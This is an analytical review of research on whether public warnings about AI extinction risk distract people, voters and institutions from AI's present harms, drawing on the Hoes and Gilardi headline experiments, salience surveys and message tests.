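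- The balanced-risk narrative calls for policies that address both existential and immediate risks.

One study reports that the number of news articles about AI surged in 2023, largely because of generative AI. It classifies 46 per cent of the articles about generative AI as negative and finds that positive coverage declined.

They argue that these narratives can steer research and policy. A government might fund research on controlling future systems if it accepts the existential-risk narrative, or on detecting deepfakes if it accepts the immediate-risk one. They suggest that each narrative may serve commercial, political or other interests, and warn that a dominant one could push aside less publicised concerns and the views of marginalised groups.

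The number and tone of articles show that coverage grew and became less favourable, but not which narrative gained, because articles about a deepfake scam and about human extinction can both be negative. The division into four narratives is a useful interpretation because it separates people who agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about why.

The claim that narratives steer research and policy is conjecture, as is the suggestion about whose interests they serve. The authors recognise that both need testing and call for independent research into the narratives' origins and effects. The existing evidence is mixed. Platforms changed their rules sooner after critical coverage, which makes some influence on AI policy plausible, but the European Parliament's narratives stayed much the same while news coverage of AI surged.

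Part of the conjecture is easier to test because it concerns what individuals worry about. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used experiments to find out whether reading about catastrophe makes people less concerned about the harms AI is already causing.

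## Whether warnings of AI catastrophe reduce concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi tested what they call the "distraction hypothesis", the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to AI's immediate harms. This could be true of individuals' worries, the priority voters give AI, or how newsrooms, funders and legislatures use their time and money. The critics who make the claim are mostly talking about institutions, but the experiments measured individuals' opinions.

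### The case that warnings distract

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The next month, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two main complaints in the editorial. One is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The other is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

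Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the argument more sharply in a 2024 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms that AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. In their view, AI companies use poor research about imaginary scenarios to misdirect regulators. Their example is a summer 2023 meeting at which executives made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden that Hanna and Bender call toothless.

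An essay in The Wire Science explains that "doomsaying is great marketing" for AI companies, because a technology able to end humanity must be a powerful one. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that these companies flood the debate with possible future risks, whereas the cigarette companies of the 1950s responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research.

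The strongest argument that warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms is that attention is limited. Summits have a fixed number of sessions, ministers have limited time, and one issue's share of news coverage can grow only if another's shrinks. But the issue that loses coverage need not be another problem with AI. A story about extinction may replace one about pensions, and it may also prompt an editor to commission a story about AI in hiring.

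### Replies to the critics

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) answers the *Nature* editorial with the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome such as human extinction was 5 per cent, 500,000 times that limit.

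Price also asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since regulators will have to deal with both and decisions made now may limit later options. This reply is mainly about whether existential risk deserves attention, and leaves open whether that attention reduces attention to present harms. It is unlikely to persuade Hanna and Bender, who dismiss as junk science the research that "AI doomers" cite.

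Swoboda and colleagues examine the causal claim itself. They reconstruct the critics' argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

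The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, the authors ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it and whether it would distract anyone.

They find little evidence of causation. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives have long dominated policy discussions in other industries too, usually by playing down risks. Politicians also addressed present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

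The authors conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. One author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper does not come from a neutral party.

Their examples show that politicians kept working on present harms, but not that they did as much as they would have without the warnings. Neither side makes that comparison. The omission matters more for the critics because they claim that the warnings have an effect.

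### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi looked for the effect in individuals, where they could control who saw a warning. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and preregistered their hypotheses, meaning that they recorded them before collecting the data. They ran three studies in 2024:

- Study 1, in February, with 3,000 Americans;
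- Study 2, in May, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons;
- Study 3, in June, with 4,800 Americans.

Each study had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about AI's benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

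Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated "capability", or how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. The authors later realised that this question might mix up how probable a problem is with how serious it is, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (the chance of the outcome within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). Study 3 used all three measures.

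The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate risks.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
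| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The authors preregistered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of those would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the adjusted figure accounts for the number of tests.

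Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the rise in capability in Study 1 clearly holds after the adjustment. This fits the view that worries about AI tend to rise together. A person who has just read that AI might escape human control may also find it easier to believe that AI will spread misinformation.

The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction. Participants who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, perhaps because losing a job seems minor next to extinction. The adjusted P of 0.051 just misses the threshold, but that is a weak reason to dismiss the result. The adjustment guards against false positives, while missing a real effect is the more serious error for a study that concludes there is no distraction.

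Study 3 is a better reason for doubt. Its estimate of +0.11 (P = 0.45) implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.40, which is compatible with a small fall in perceived impact but not with a fall of 0.42 points.

The replication was not exact, however. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 were all American and rated every statement. The two estimates differ by 0.53 points, which is more than chance would usually produce, so one of these changes may have affected the result. Even an average that gives both studies equal weight shows a fall of only 0.15 to 0.2 points, which suggests that any distraction of this kind is slight.

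A more serious limitation is that the headlines were a weak stimulus. In Study 3 they raised the perceived capability of AI to cause a catastrophe by 6 per cent of the five-point scale and 3 per cent of the ten-point scale. Reading about extinction is unlikely to change people's views on biased hiring software if it hardly changes their views on extinction.

The participants had also lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT, including the extinction statement, so the warnings might already have distracted them from present harms before the studies began. But people in Study 3 still rated immediate risks well above existential ones on capability and likelihood, which would be surprising if the warnings had drawn much concern away.

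Respondents rated the impact of immediate and catastrophic risks about equally. This is odd, because catastrophic risks could include the end of humanity, and it suggests that a ten-point scale cannot separate the most severe impacts. The finding that people worry more about immediate risks therefore depends on how likely they think those risks are.

Separate ratings are an indirect test of whether risks compete for concern, because participants can rate every risk highly without choosing between them. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in the first two studies to rank the risks, and they measured support for a petition on responsible AI development. They report that bias, misinformation and job losses remained top priorities even after warnings of catastrophe. But they based their conclusion about whether such warnings distract from present harms mainly on the separate ratings, and Study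 3, the largest, did not include rankings.

The article's title states flatly that existential-risk narratives "do not distract". Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The data support Hoes's wording for a single exposure to five headlines.

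### How much priority voters give AI

People can worry about AI without letting it affect their vote or doing anything else about it. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The statements were about the economic effects of automation and AI, not extinction.

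Among respondents who read no statement, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent said they would sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about three points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but they did not find this effect for the pessimistic warning.

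Two further results are relevant to the headline experiments. Only about 3 per cent of participants signed a petition on Change.org, so far fewer people act than say they intend to. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference in the groups' policy preferences. If a politician's statement about jobs has no lasting effect, five headlines about extinction probably have none either. Neither experiment tested the effect of years of repetition.

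In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that existential-risk messages have not mobilised the public despite nearly three years of publicity. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

The paper also describes a test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Overall, messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second, and those about existential risk last. Because participants had to choose between messages, the test comes close to measuring competition between themes directly, which separate ratings cannot do. It does not show whether hearing about extinction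 first would have made the messages about jobs less compelling.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand rules on AI. They present the results as a reason to campaign on jobs and children, to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They therefore had a stake in finding a message that works, but no obvious stake in finding that messages about extinction fail.

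Their psychological explanations are less well supported than the results of the message test. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and ignore dangers far from their own lives, but they did not test any of these explanations using warnings about AI. They acknowledge a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion about nuclear war, but they respond that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities.

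It is unclear whether the public is becoming less worried about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues say concern is steady at around 60 per cent, citing a British government survey and Seismic's own polling. A blog post, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, also cites Seismic but reports a fall from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. The figures differ so much that they probably come from different questions, and neither set is good evidence of a trend.

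Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025 and found that AI ranked low as an issue in its own right, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht doubts the common expectation that AI will soon rank alongside the cost of living or abortion, and predicts that "AI politics will be about politics, not AI".

The American midterm elections of November 2026 partly support this. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, AI was a newly prominent issue, and candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children using chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the publication Transformer, found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Jobs and children were also the strongest themes in Seismic's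 message test. Candidates were campaigning on present harms after more than three years of prominent warnings about extinction, which is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the distraction hypothesis.

### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

The critics' argument is most plausible for institutions, because their time and budgets are limited. The best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Swoboda and colleagues concede that it emphasised existential risk, but consider this normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming and not on local air pollution. Their defence is reasonable, but in making it they also accept that the organisers had to choose which risks to emphasise.

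Legislators may respond to warnings that have little effect on voters. The blog post that reports falling public concern also credits a three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, with persuading more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures. A small group of committed politicians can put an issue on the political agenda without any change in public opinion, and surveys of the public would not detect this.

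Newspaper coverage of AI offers less support for the hypothesis because existential risk has been a minor theme. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news stresses caution more than innovation, but that caution could be about existential risk or present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found that organisations working on AI ethics kept receiving funding as interest in existential risk grew.

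Some researchers think warnings of AI catastrophe affect how governments approach policy more than how much they care about present harms. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines how narratives about AI risk constrain what governments decide and do. *The Policy Umwelt* (2026) argues that such narratives also limit which policies people can conceive of. If so, an official might care as much as ever about discrimination but think of regulation mainly as controlling the largest models.

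Newsom raised a similar objection to the Californian bill on catastrophic risk. It covered only the largest models, and he argued that smaller, specialised ones could be just as disruptive. The narrative had therefore not limited what he could imagine, although he vetoed the bill partly because he feared it would burden the state's AI companies.

The method of the Swiss studies could test the institutional claim more directly, by showing whether newspapers or legislators tend to pay less attention to present harms after they start paying more attention to existential risk. Researchers would have to measure both kinds of attention as shares of all news or all speeches. If they used shares of AI coverage alone, more coverage of existential risk would tend to reduce the share for present harms even if the number of articles about those harms had not changed.
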